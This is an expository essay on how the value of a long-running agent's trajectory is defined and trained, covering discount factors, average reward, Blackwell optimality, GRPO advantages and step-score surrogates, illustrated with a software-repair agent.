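# The value of a long-running agent: discounting, final outcomes and step-by-step scores

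## What the value of an agent's trajectory means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act repeatedly and receive rewards depending on what happens. Its central quantity is value, the average total reward an agent gets from a given way of behaving. The mathematics goes back to operations research in the 1950s and is the same for a robot arm, a chess program or a language model that spends an hour repairing code.

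People use the word "value" for the result they want, the number they measure and the number they feed to a training algorithm. These differ more often than one would expect from the notation.

### A software-repair agent

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to repair bugs in open-source Python projects. In each attempt, the model receives a bug report and writes a command, which might search the files, change some lines or run a program. A sandboxed computer executes the command and returns the printed output, any error messages and an exit code. The model reads these and writes another command, continuing for dozens of rounds until it issues the command "submit". A test suite then runs on the altered code. The last step earns a reward of 1 if the patch passes and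 0 if it fails, and every earlier step earns 0.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the bug report to the final reward. The policy, here the language model, is the rule that gives the probability of each next action after each history. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's commands (the files, the running processes and the tests).

The same policy can produce different trajectories on the same task because the model picks its words partly at random. If an agent attempts the same bug ten times, some attempts may succeed where others fail. The agent that Golubev and colleagues trained solved 39.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 GitHub issues, with one attempt at each. With ten attempts at each, it solved 58.4% at least once. The environment can also add randomness. To limit this, the researchers ran the tests for their training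 tasks 50 times and removed the tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results.

The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

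### Return, value and advantage

The return of a trajectory with T steps is the sum of its rewards, with later ones possibly counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum. A return belongs to a single trajectory, and nobody knows it in advance. The value of a policy π is the average return:

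J(π) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) r_t ]

Here E is the average over all the trajectories that the policy can produce in the given environment, each weighted by its probability. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the policy with the highest J is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. For the repair agent with γ = 1, each return is 1 or 0, so J(π) is the probability of a passing patch.

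One can ask the same question partway through an attempt, and three more definitions follow from doing so:

- V(s), the state value, is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows π.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected return from s if the agent takes action a first and follows π after that.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of a, the amount by which a beats the policy's average behaviour from the same state.

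Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices in a state, so an advantage measures how good an action is relative to that average, not how good the state is. V also satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore improve its estimate of V after every step instead of waiting for the trajectory to end. A model that learns to predict V, either this way or from completed returns, is called a critic.

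Suppose the repair agent can fix a bug in two ways. Route A patches the function where the error shows up, which takes 20 turns and passes the tests 70% of the time. Route B traces the fault to its source and rewrites the code there, which takes 60 turns and passes 80% of the time. On both routes the reward arrives on the last turn. Without discounting, Q is 0.70 for route A and 0.80 for route B. If the policy picks each route half the time, V at the fork is 0.75, and the advantages are −0.05 and +0.05. If the policy always takes route B, V at the fork is 0.80, and the 40 extra turns don't reduce it. A discount factor γ below 1 would reduce route B's value by a larger proportion because its reward arrives later, so the ranking could depend on γ.

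### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

Researchers call a task that ends, such as a repair attempt, episodic. Discounting is optional in episodic tasks, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that work on language models commonly sets γ to 1 because the sequences have finite length. In a finite task, the value also depends on the time remaining, so the state has to include it. An agent with two turns left is worse off than an agent with fifty, even if both are working on identical code.

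Other tasks have no natural end. For example, an agent that keeps a server running might earn 1 for every step without a failure. Over an unlimited future, its total reward is infinite whether its policy fails once a year or once an hour, so the total can't be used to rank the two policies. One remedy that Murphy describes is to use the average reward per step instead. The other is to set γ below 1, which keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. A reward of 1 per step forever then adds up to 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

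The same expression, 1/(1−γ), is the rule of thumb for the effective horizon, the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter much. Murphy treats discounting as if the interaction had a probability of 1−γ of ending at every step, so with γ = 0.99 it would last about 100 steps on average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the effective horizon exactly, as the smallest number of steps H after which all later rewards together carry at most a chosen share η of the total weight. The share remaining after H steps is γ^H. With γ = 0.99, the 100 steps given by the rule of thumb carry most of the weight, but the remaining 37% is too much to ignore. Reducing the remainder to 5% takes 299 steps, and reducing it to 1% takes 459.

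Researchers often measure value only up to a cutoff they choose. *Habitats* (2026), a framework for evolving agents' objectives, stops its evaluation runs after at most 1,000 steps in its simulated-physics tasks and adds up the rewards to that point, without estimating the rewards that would have followed.

### What the agent sees

The state of the repair agent's environment is the complete condition of a computer, including every file and running process. The agent sees only what its commands print. A model in which the agent cannot observe the full state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and Golubev and colleagues define their task as one. The agent can base its decisions only on the history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done.

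V and Q then become functions of histories. Suppose the output so far leaves two possible conditions of the code equally likely. The agent's present plan succeeds 90% of the time in one and 30% in the other, so the value of that history is the average, 0.60. A command that reveals which condition holds can be worth a turn, even though it repairs nothing. In theory, the best policy keeps a probability distribution over the hidden states and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", and a language-model agent reads the text so far instead.

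The model often does not read the full history of a long task, because the history outgrows its input and the surrounding software trims or summarises it. In the definitions used by *SCAD* (2026), a training method for long tasks, the agent's action depends on the context that the software shows the model, while the environment's response depends on the full history. Two different histories can therefore produce the same context and the same action probabilities but have different values.

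### Tokens and turns

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes how an agent's steps can be counted either in tokens or in turns, where a turn is a complete response or tool call. If each token is an action, the next state is the old text with that token added, whereas after a turn the environment responds in ways the agent cannot fully predict. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, an average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

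*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when γ = 1, counting time in turns or in tokens gives every attempt the same return, so long as the reward and the stopping rules are the same. When γ is below 1, the two returns can differ greatly. For example, if an attempt lasts 64 turns, the model writes 200 tokens per turn and γ is 0.999, a reward at the end keeps 94% of its weight when discounted per turn but only about three millionths when discounted per token.

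Robot builders face the same problem with physical time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that γ is part of the objective and is distinct from the interval between samples. A controller that runs twice as often with the same γ looks only half as many seconds ahead, so a discount factor has no definite meaning unless its unit of step is also given.

Some evidence suggests that turns are a more natural unit than tokens for agents. Ren and colleagues examined a critic's predictions along 2,048 trajectories of a search agent and found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within a trajectory. However, this result comes from a single training run, and the predictions are learned estimates of value.

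### Final outcomes and step scores

The repair agent's reward is a terminal outcome, which the tests measure once, at the end. A stepwise surrogate, or step score, is a measure taken along the way to stand in for the outcome or to predict it. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for instance, trains software agents with a process reward model, a model trained to score intermediate steps. It scores them against a rubric, and the training uses both these scores and the result of running the final code.

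Some intermediate rewards measure something valuable in itself, while others are surrogates. If an agent works through a queue of support tickets, each ticket it resolves has value of its own, so the reward for it belongs in the return. Opening the right file during a repair is worth nothing unless the bug gets fixed, so a score for opening it is a surrogate.

A step's score also doesn't always carry information about that step. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), most stepwise training methods compute each step's score by discounting the trajectory's reward backwards from the end. With a single terminal reward R, step t receives γ^(T−t) R, which depends only on the outcome and the distance to the end, not on what the agent did at step t.

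The ideal step score for predicting the outcome would be V, because V is defined as the expected return from that point on. Nobody knows V for a realistic agent. Working out which steps were responsible for an outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

### Target, estimate and training signal

The maintainer of a software project wants a repair agent to produce patches that fix the bug and that she would accept into the code base. The target is the probability that the agent produces such a patch. A benchmark estimates this probability as the share of sampled attempts that passed the tests. The training algorithm uses a third number, which is based on the tests but which engineers have altered to improve learning.

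The gap between target and estimate can be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were written by people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled its results by that baseline. Even after scaling, the test-based scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the size of the gap may not apply to agents of late 2026, though it seems safe to say there is a gap to check for.

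Correct code can also fail a test. OpenAI points out that tests from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change, and a different but correct fix may not pass. METR looked for such cases in a small sample of 27 issues and found one.

Chance also affects the measured difference between routes. If someone ran 100 attempts on each of the two routes above, the true difference would be 10 points, but the measured difference would have a standard error of about 6 points. Route A would look at least as good as route B roughly one time in twenty.

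In training, Golubev and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the test result. The penalty starts once an attempt reaches a set number of turns and grows linearly to 1 at the turn limit. An attempt that fixes the bug on the last permitted turn therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as a quick failure. That attempt would still count as a success on the benchmark, and the maintainer would presumably be as pleased with the patch as with one produced in fewer turns.

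Other papers use a training signal that differs from their measure of success. *Habitats* discounts rewards during training but not in evaluation. *TRCA* (2026) measures a whole attempt by whether the agent completed the task, but trains the agent mainly on step-level rewards. In *SCAD*, a teacher model gives feedback on intermediate steps, while final success remains the objective. This mismatch is not a problem in itself, because a training signal should be judged by whether the resulting policy has a high value by the measure one cares about.

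### How a score becomes a training signal

A common last stage is to compare several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The older method, PPO, trains a critic alongside the policy, usually a model of about the same size. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of trajectories for one task and compares each reward with the group's average:

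Â_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward of trajectory i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The group mean roughly estimates V at the start of the task, so the numerator estimates how far trajectory i's reward is above or below the policy's average.

If four attempts at one bug earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and lowers it for every token in the others. This penalises the useful commands in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that caused the failure. In Zhang's example, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 leads to the same penalty for dozens of correct later actions. GRPO can also use step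 scores where they exist, in which case a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end.

If all four attempts at the bug succeed, the policy's value on that bug is probably close to 1, but every advantage is 0, so the group contributes nothing to training. Golubev and colleagues, who sample ten attempts per problem, drop such groups.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With two successes in four attempts, the advantages are +1 and −1. A single success gets +1.73 in a group of four attempts and +3 in a group of ten.

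The length of the attempts can distort the comparison further. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes two attempts at one task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. One succeeded in 14 turns and the other failed after 50. Some training systems store each turn as a separate example, and averaging the outcome over those examples gives 14/64, or 0.22, although one of the two attempts succeeded. Golubev and colleagues used an update rule that averages over tokens, which also gives longer attempts more influence on what the policy learns.

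## The case for counting later results less

People defend a discount factor γ below 1 for several unrelated reasons, which don't all support the same value. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economics and psychology of choices over time, distinguishes time preference from time discounting. Time preference means wanting a benefit now rather than the same benefit later. Time discounting covers every reason for caring less about a later consequence, including the chance that it never comes. An agent's designer can therefore reject time preference and still have good reasons to discount.

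### Time preference

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that a person values a stream of income by adding up the utility at each moment, multiplied by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate over time. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson was mainly looking for a way to measure utility, and that discounting was a step in the procedure. Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula.

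Tjalling Koopmans gave the model a firmer basis. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, starts from postulates about how someone values endless sequences of outcomes and derives impatience from them for broad classes of sequences. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, on the HET Website, sets out the postulates in symbols. One of them, non-complementarity, requires that the ranking of two futures not depend on what happens in the first period, and vice versa. Another, stationarity, requires that if two sequences begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else forward one period leaves their ranking unchanged. In the additive version of the model, the value of a sequence then has the form

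V(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = u(x₁) + γ V(x₂, x₃, …)

If the same good outcome repeats forever, its value must satisfy V = u + γV. With γ = 1, this has no finite solution unless u is 0, so anyone who wants a finite value for every endless sequence has to discount. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) later found and repaired technical faults in Koopmans's analysis, such as an unforeseen implication that utility is bounded.

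This result is about endless futures, so it gives no reason to count later results less when valuing a repair attempt with a limit of 100 turns. Frederick and colleagues also stress that Koopmans never claimed the postulates were realistic or that people ought to follow them.

Frederick and colleagues find the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument for time preference the most compelling. Parfit argues that our psychological connections to our future selves weaken with time, so it can't be irrational to care less about a future self who shares fewer of our hopes and plans. Whatever the argument's merits over decades, it has little force for a software maintainer who waits an hour for a patch.

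### A chance that the task ends

A better argument for most agents is that the task might stop before the reward arrives. Suppose that after every step some outside event ends the task with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. A user might close the session, for example, or a machine might fail. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the task has survived the t−1 earlier chances to end, which has probability γ^(t−1). Its expected total reward, with no discounting at all, is therefore

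Σ γ^(t−1) E[r_t]

where E[r_t] is the expected reward at step t if the task is still running. This is exactly the discounted value J(π) of the previous section. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, offer this as a philosophical justification for exponential discounting.

Under this reading, γ describes the environment, and an engineer could estimate it from logs of interrupted sessions. Lattimore and Hutter note that one can instead leave the rewards undiscounted and build the risk of delay into the environment. If the simulated environment already ends attempts at random, the engineer should not also set γ below 1 to account for that risk, because that would count the same risk twice.

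The derivation also holds only if the chance of ending is the same at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) develops methods for more general discount functions, which would suit tasks whose end time follows some other distribution. If the deadline is known, for instance, every step before it should have a weight of 1 and every step after it a weight of 0.

### Costs and endless tasks

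Even an agent that faces no interruptions uses computing time and keeps somebody waiting. The direct way to count this is to subtract a cost c for each step. The two repair routes in the previous section are then worth 0.70 − 20c for route A and 0.80 − 60c for route B, which are equal at c = 0.0025. If a passing patch is worth $100, route A is better once a step costs more than 25 cents.

Discounting is often used instead of an explicit penalty for each turn. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* mentions saving time and energy as a reason for autonomous agents to prefer earlier rewards. Discounting is convenient because nobody has to choose the size of the penalty, but a penalty is easier to check than a discount factor.

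Besides keeping the total reward finite in endless tasks, discounting makes computation easier. An algorithm can start from any guess at the best achievable value of each state and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the error is guaranteed to shrink unless γ = 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that standard methods for discounted problems need no assumptions about the structure of the environment, whereas most recent methods for maximising average reward need assumptions that can be very hard to check.

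This is a reason for using some γ below 1, but not for thinking that later results matter less. It also favours a low γ, because computation grows with 1/(1−γ), while a designer who cares about distant rewards wants a high γ.

### Keeping to a plan

The arguments so far don't explain why the weights should shrink exponentially. The usual alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of t the weight 1/(1+kt). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that humans and animals discount this way.

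A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day has a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Today the $100 is worth 100/7 = $14.29 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = $15.28, so the discounter plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and worth $100, while the $110 is a day away and worth 110/1.2 = $91.67. The discounter now takes the $100, although only the date has changed.

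An exponential discounter can't reverse its preference in this way. One extra day always multiplies the weight by γ, so the choice depends only on whether 110γ is more than 100. If γ is above 0.909, the discounter waits, both on day 0 and on day 30.

Frederick and colleagues report that experimenters have observed such reversals in people and pigeons. In one study they describe, Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. The evidence for a steadily falling rate is weaker than this study suggests, because the decline disappeared when Frederick and colleagues left out studies with horizons of a year or less.

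An agent with inconsistent plans can miss out on a lot of reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps and so on. If the agent counts only the present step and the next one, with equal weight, it always prefers to wait one more step. It always plans to take the reward at the next step, never does, and earns nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

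Lattimore and Hutter also prove which discounting schemes avoid this. An agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at a later time are proportional to the weights it gave the same dates at the start. If the weights depend only on the delay, the ratio between the weights for one delay and the next must be constant, which leaves only exponential discounting, as Robert Strotz had shown in 1955. A fixed deadline is also consistent, because the agent's weights then depend on the date. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls exponential discounting the only consistent form, which is true only of weights based on delay alone.

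The same theorem justifies hyperbolic weights in one situation. Suppose the agent faces a constant but unknown risk of interruption, and its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Its probability of surviving to time t is then exactly 1/(1+kt). If it survives 30 days, it should conclude that the risk is probably lower than it thought. Bayes' rule reduces k from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 0.029. The $110 is then worth $106.94 on day 30, so the agent waits as it had planned. The reversal came from still using k = 0.2 on day 30.

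For a learning agent, this means the policy has to depend on time. Fedus and colleagues built an agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting with familiar learning methods, but *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises their approach for overlooking the need for time-dependent policies. With exponential discounting in an endless task, the agent can ignore how much time has passed, which is a practical advantage.

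### Discount factors that depend on the state

An agent can be consistent over time without using the same γ everywhere. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks what form of discounting follows from rational choice. He starts with the four axioms of expected-utility theory, which imply that an agent ranks its possible futures by the average of some utility function U. He then adds three more axioms. The first requires the agent to be indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour. Dynamic consistency requires it to rank its plans for what follows an action the same way just before and just after that action. Horizon continuity requires that what the agent does far enough in the future make a negligible difference.

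The discount factor comes out of dynamic consistency. Two utility functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their scale and by an added constant. So for each state s and action a, the utility before the action must be a rescaled and shifted version of the expected utility after it:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

Here Π is the policy the agent follows from the next state s′. The added constant R serves as the reward and the scale Γ as the discount factor. Under the axioms, Γ can vary across states and actions, and can even exceed 1 for some of them, provided there is discounting in the long run.

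Pitis gives an example of preferences that satisfy the axioms but that a fixed γ can't represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to seven possible walks. If one chooses rewards to fit the best walks with γ = 0.9, two of the other walks get values of −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order. He proves that the order is wrong for every fixed γ below 1.

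Earlier theorists had capped the discount factor at 1. Epstein (1983), who extended Koopmans's postulates to uncertain outcomes, assumed that every conceivable sequence has a bounded utility, which implies the cap. Pitis replies that many conceivable sequences can't happen, and that a chess program, for example, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it plays the same pawn move forever.

A variable discount factor fits the survival argument well. If one command is more likely than another to crash the repair agent's sandbox, results after that command should get less weight.

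Pitis also shows that for any fixed γ below 1, one can construct rewards that give the best policy exactly its true utility. But the ranking of the other policies may be wrong, as in the cliff example. Since an agent in training is nearly always choosing among imperfect policies, I think ranking those correctly matters more than valuing the best one exactly.

The axioms don't settle whether γ should be below 1 at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* goes further with its own set of axioms.

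That 2022 paper adds one axiom about timing to the four axioms of expected-utility theory and derives a discount factor from all five. The factor equals 1 at every step if and only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. A rational agent may therefore discount later results but doesn't have to.

### How close to 1 γ has to be

On the two repair routes the reward arrives on turn 20 or turn 60, so discounting multiplies it by γ^19 or γ^59:

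| γ | Route A (70%, 20 turns) | Route B (80%, 60 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.578 | 0.442 |
| 0.999 | 0.687 | 0.754 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

The ranking of the two routes flips where 0.70 γ^19 = 0.80 γ^59, which means γ^40 = 0.875 and γ ≈ 0.9967. If γ is read as the chance of surviving each turn, route A is better when the risk of interruption is more than about 1 in 300 per turn. If there is no such risk and turns use few resources, using γ = 0.99 leads to choosing the worse route, A.

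Route B stays ahead for every discount factor between 0.9967 and 1. David Blackwell generalised this idea in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the proof that at least one such policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross only finitely often. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking never changes after the last crossing below 1. They define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. For the choice between the two routes, it is 0.9967.

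Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this to argue that discounting can save steps without sacrificing success. They consider language models that reason at length before answering and earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful attempts, H the maximum length and ε = 1−γ. Then

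J(π) = p (1 − ε(L − 1)) + remainder

where the remainder is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)ε² in size. For route B at γ = 0.999, the formula without the remainder gives 0.753, close to the exact 0.754. At γ = 0.99 it gives 0.328 instead of 0.442, so it is a good guide only when ε is small compared with 1/H.

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero and any difference in p outweighs it, so the length term decides only between policies with the same p. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. If a third route also passed 80% of the time but took 90 turns, route B would score higher for any γ between 0 and 1, but the two would tie at γ = 1. This is probably the strongest argument for discounting in tasks that end, because it applies even for someone who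 cares about success above everything else.

The theorem assumes a limit on length and a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. It doesn't cover an agent that earns a reward for each support ticket it resolves, where discounting also changes how much the later tickets count. Ayoub and colleagues also assume a finite set of policies, which guarantees that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. With infinitely many policies, success rates can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, and there may be no γ below 1 that ranks all the policies correctly. A language model's adjustable probabilities allow infinitely many policies, so the researchers apply the result to models that always choose their most probable token when deployed, which allows only finitely many.

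Ayoub and colleagues also describe a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting in this setting. But the two appear to differ when some attempts fail, because L in their formula counts only successful attempts. A failure is worth 0 whether it takes 10 turns or 200, so discounting gives an agent no reason to abandon a hopeless bug early, while a penalty per turn does.

The main difficulty is that the safe range of γ depends on the problem. If route B passed 71% of the time instead of 80%, the order would flip at a γ of about 0.9996 instead of 0.9967. For a finite collection of tasks, Ayoub and colleagues take the highest of the tasks' thresholds, so a single near-tie can set the threshold for all of them. They also prove a general bound on the threshold, but it is far too strict to use. For a problem with only ten states, one starting state, no randomness and rewards of 0 or 1, γ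 is guaranteed safe only if 1−γ is below roughly 10^−154.

Actual thresholds are usually much less extreme, but some still require very long horizons. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games that include Markov decision processes as a special case. It cites examples with random transitions in which 1/(1−γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states. With 90 states, that is an effective horizon of about a billion steps.

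Ayoub and colleagues choose γ by trial, lowering it from 1 until training accuracy starts to fall below that of undiscounted training. In their experiments, this shortened answers with little change in accuracy on most benchmarks. However, they test γ only on the training tasks. If the slower method has a smaller advantage on a new task, or needs many more steps, the threshold may be closer to 1, and the same γ would then favour the quicker, less reliable method.

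## The case against discounting as part of the goal

A constant risk of interruption justifies a discount factor, but many tasks carry no such risk. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call a discount factor "artificial" if nothing in the environment corresponds to it. Such a factor is part of the solution method, not the task. On this view, value should be the plain sum of rewards in a task that ends, and the average reward per step in a task that doesn't.

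Researchers mostly leave discounting out when they report results. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues observe in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) that practitioners usually judge an agent by its undiscounted return, even if they trained it with γ below 1. Dewanto and Gallagher add that evaluation runs typically have a fixed length. If γ described a chance of stopping, the lengths would be random.

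### Average reward

The average reward of a policy π is

r̄(π) = lim (1/T) E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ] as T → ∞

For the agent that keeps a server running, the average reward is 0.9 if it loses one step in 10 to failures and 0.999 if it loses one in 1,000. Under mild conditions, the share of time a policy spends in each state s settles in the long run to d(s), the stationary distribution. The average reward is then the sum of the expected rewards in each state, weighted by d(s). It is the same for every starting state, unless the agent can get trapped in separate parts of the environment.

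Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, uses an older result to show how average reward relates to discounted value:

V_γ(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + b(s) + e_γ(s)

The term b(s), called the bias value, is the total extra reward an agent collects by starting in s, compared with earning r̄ at every step. The error term e_γ(s) vanishes as γ approaches 1. In one of Schneckenreither's examples, r̄ is 1 and γ is 0.99, so every state's value includes the same constant term of 100. Two actions in one state have values of 100.502 and 100.482. An error of 0.1% in a learned estimate can therefore reverse their order.

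Average reward also has a weakness, because it ignores anything that happens only finitely often. If two policies both reach 0.999 per step but one first spends 10,000 steps offline, their average rewards are equal. Dewanto and Gallagher describe an extreme case, in which modeling the end of a task as a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing gives every policy an average reward of 0.

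They suggest modelling the restart instead, with an extra step that takes the agent from the end of one attempt to the start of the next. In their tests on two tasks, average-reward training with restarts performed the same as training on the plain sum. But the two measures can rank options differently. If each restart counts as one step, repair route A earns 0.70 per 21 steps and route B earns 0.80 per 61 steps, so the plain sum favours B and the average favours A. In 1,281 steps, route A attempts 61 bugs and fixes about 43, while route B attempts 21 and fixes about 17. Someone who rejects discounting must still decide how much time matters, because the plain sum suits a maintainer who wants one particular bug fixed, while the average suits one with an endless backlog and limited computing time.

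### Why discounting may not rank policies

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting usually fails to define a best policy for endless tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre.

The argument starts from the usual definition, under which a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. This definition doesn't rank two policies if each is better than the other in some states.

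Under discounting, one policy can be better than another in some states and worse in others. This does no harm if the agent can store a separate choice for each state, because it can then combine the best choices into a policy that is best in every state. But a realistic agent is a neural network with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, so changing its behaviour in one state also changes its behaviour in others. The network usually can't represent the policy that is best everywhere, and among the policies it can represent, there is generally none that beats all the others in every state.

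Suppose, for example, that support tickets alternate forever between billing questions and technical ones. The agent can't tell them apart, so it has to use the same procedure for both. Procedure A earns 2 on each billing ticket and 0 on each technical one. Procedure B earns 0 on billing tickets and 2.1 on technical ones. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| | Next ticket is billing | Next ticket is technical | Average reward |
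|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 10.53 | 9.47 | 1.00 |
| Procedure B | 9.95 | 11.05 | 1.05 |

Procedure A is better when the next ticket is about billing, and procedure B is better when it is technical. To choose between them, the designer needs a single number for each procedure, such as a weighted average of its values over the states.

Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there. In the example this share is one half for each kind of ticket, which gives 10.0 for procedure A and 10.5 for procedure B. These are the average rewards multiplied by 10, and the same thing happens in general:

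Σ d(s) V_γ(s) = r̄/(1−γ)

If the first state comes from the stationary distribution, so does every later one. The expected reward at every step is then the policy's average reward, r̄, and the discounted sum is r̄/(1−γ). Discounting scales every policy's value by the same factor, so the objective ranks policies exactly as average reward does.

In each state, ordinary discounted algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value from that state. They never average over states, and their choices depend on γ, so they are not guaranteed to maximise average reward at every value of γ.

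The other remedy is to raise γ. In the ticket example, procedure B is better before both kinds of ticket once γ exceeds 2/2.1, or about 0.952. Thresholds like this are the basis of Blackwell optimality, but Naik and colleagues argue that they are hard to rely on because they depend on how long actions take to have their consequences, which the designer doesn't know in advance. They add that most learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher found a threshold of about 0.83 in a small navigation task. In other experiments, the threshold changed with the number of states and the rewards, even within one family of tasks.

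### The printer loop

A standard example shows what happens below the threshold. In Schneckenreither's version, an agent repeatedly chooses between two errands. The printer loop takes 5 steps and pays 5 at the end, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and pays 20, an average of 2. (Schneckenreither's text gives the second reward as 10, but the averages and the threshold in the same passage require 20.)

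If the agent always repeats the same loop, the discounted values at the point of choice are

printer: 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)  mail: 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰)

Since 1−γ¹⁰ equals (1−γ⁵)(1+γ⁵), the mail loop has the higher value only if 4γ⁵ > 1+γ⁵, which simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ > 0.8027. At γ = 0.9 the mail loop has a value of 11.90, compared with 8.01 for the printer loop. At γ = 0.8 the printer loop has the slightly higher value, 3.05 compared with 3.01, so an agent with that discount factor runs the printer loop forever and earns half the reward it could.

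Few people would use a γ of 0.8, but the threshold rises with the length of the loops. If both errands took 100 times as long and gave 100 times the reward, the averages would still be 1 and 2, but the threshold would be 0.9978. An agent with γ = 0.99 would then choose the worse loop.

### Fixing where the agent starts

Discounting does give a single ranking of policies if the designer specifies where the agent starts, because J(π) then assigns one number to every policy, whether or not the task ends. The claim in the title of Naik and colleagues' paper is therefore true of the state-by-state definition but not of discounting in general.

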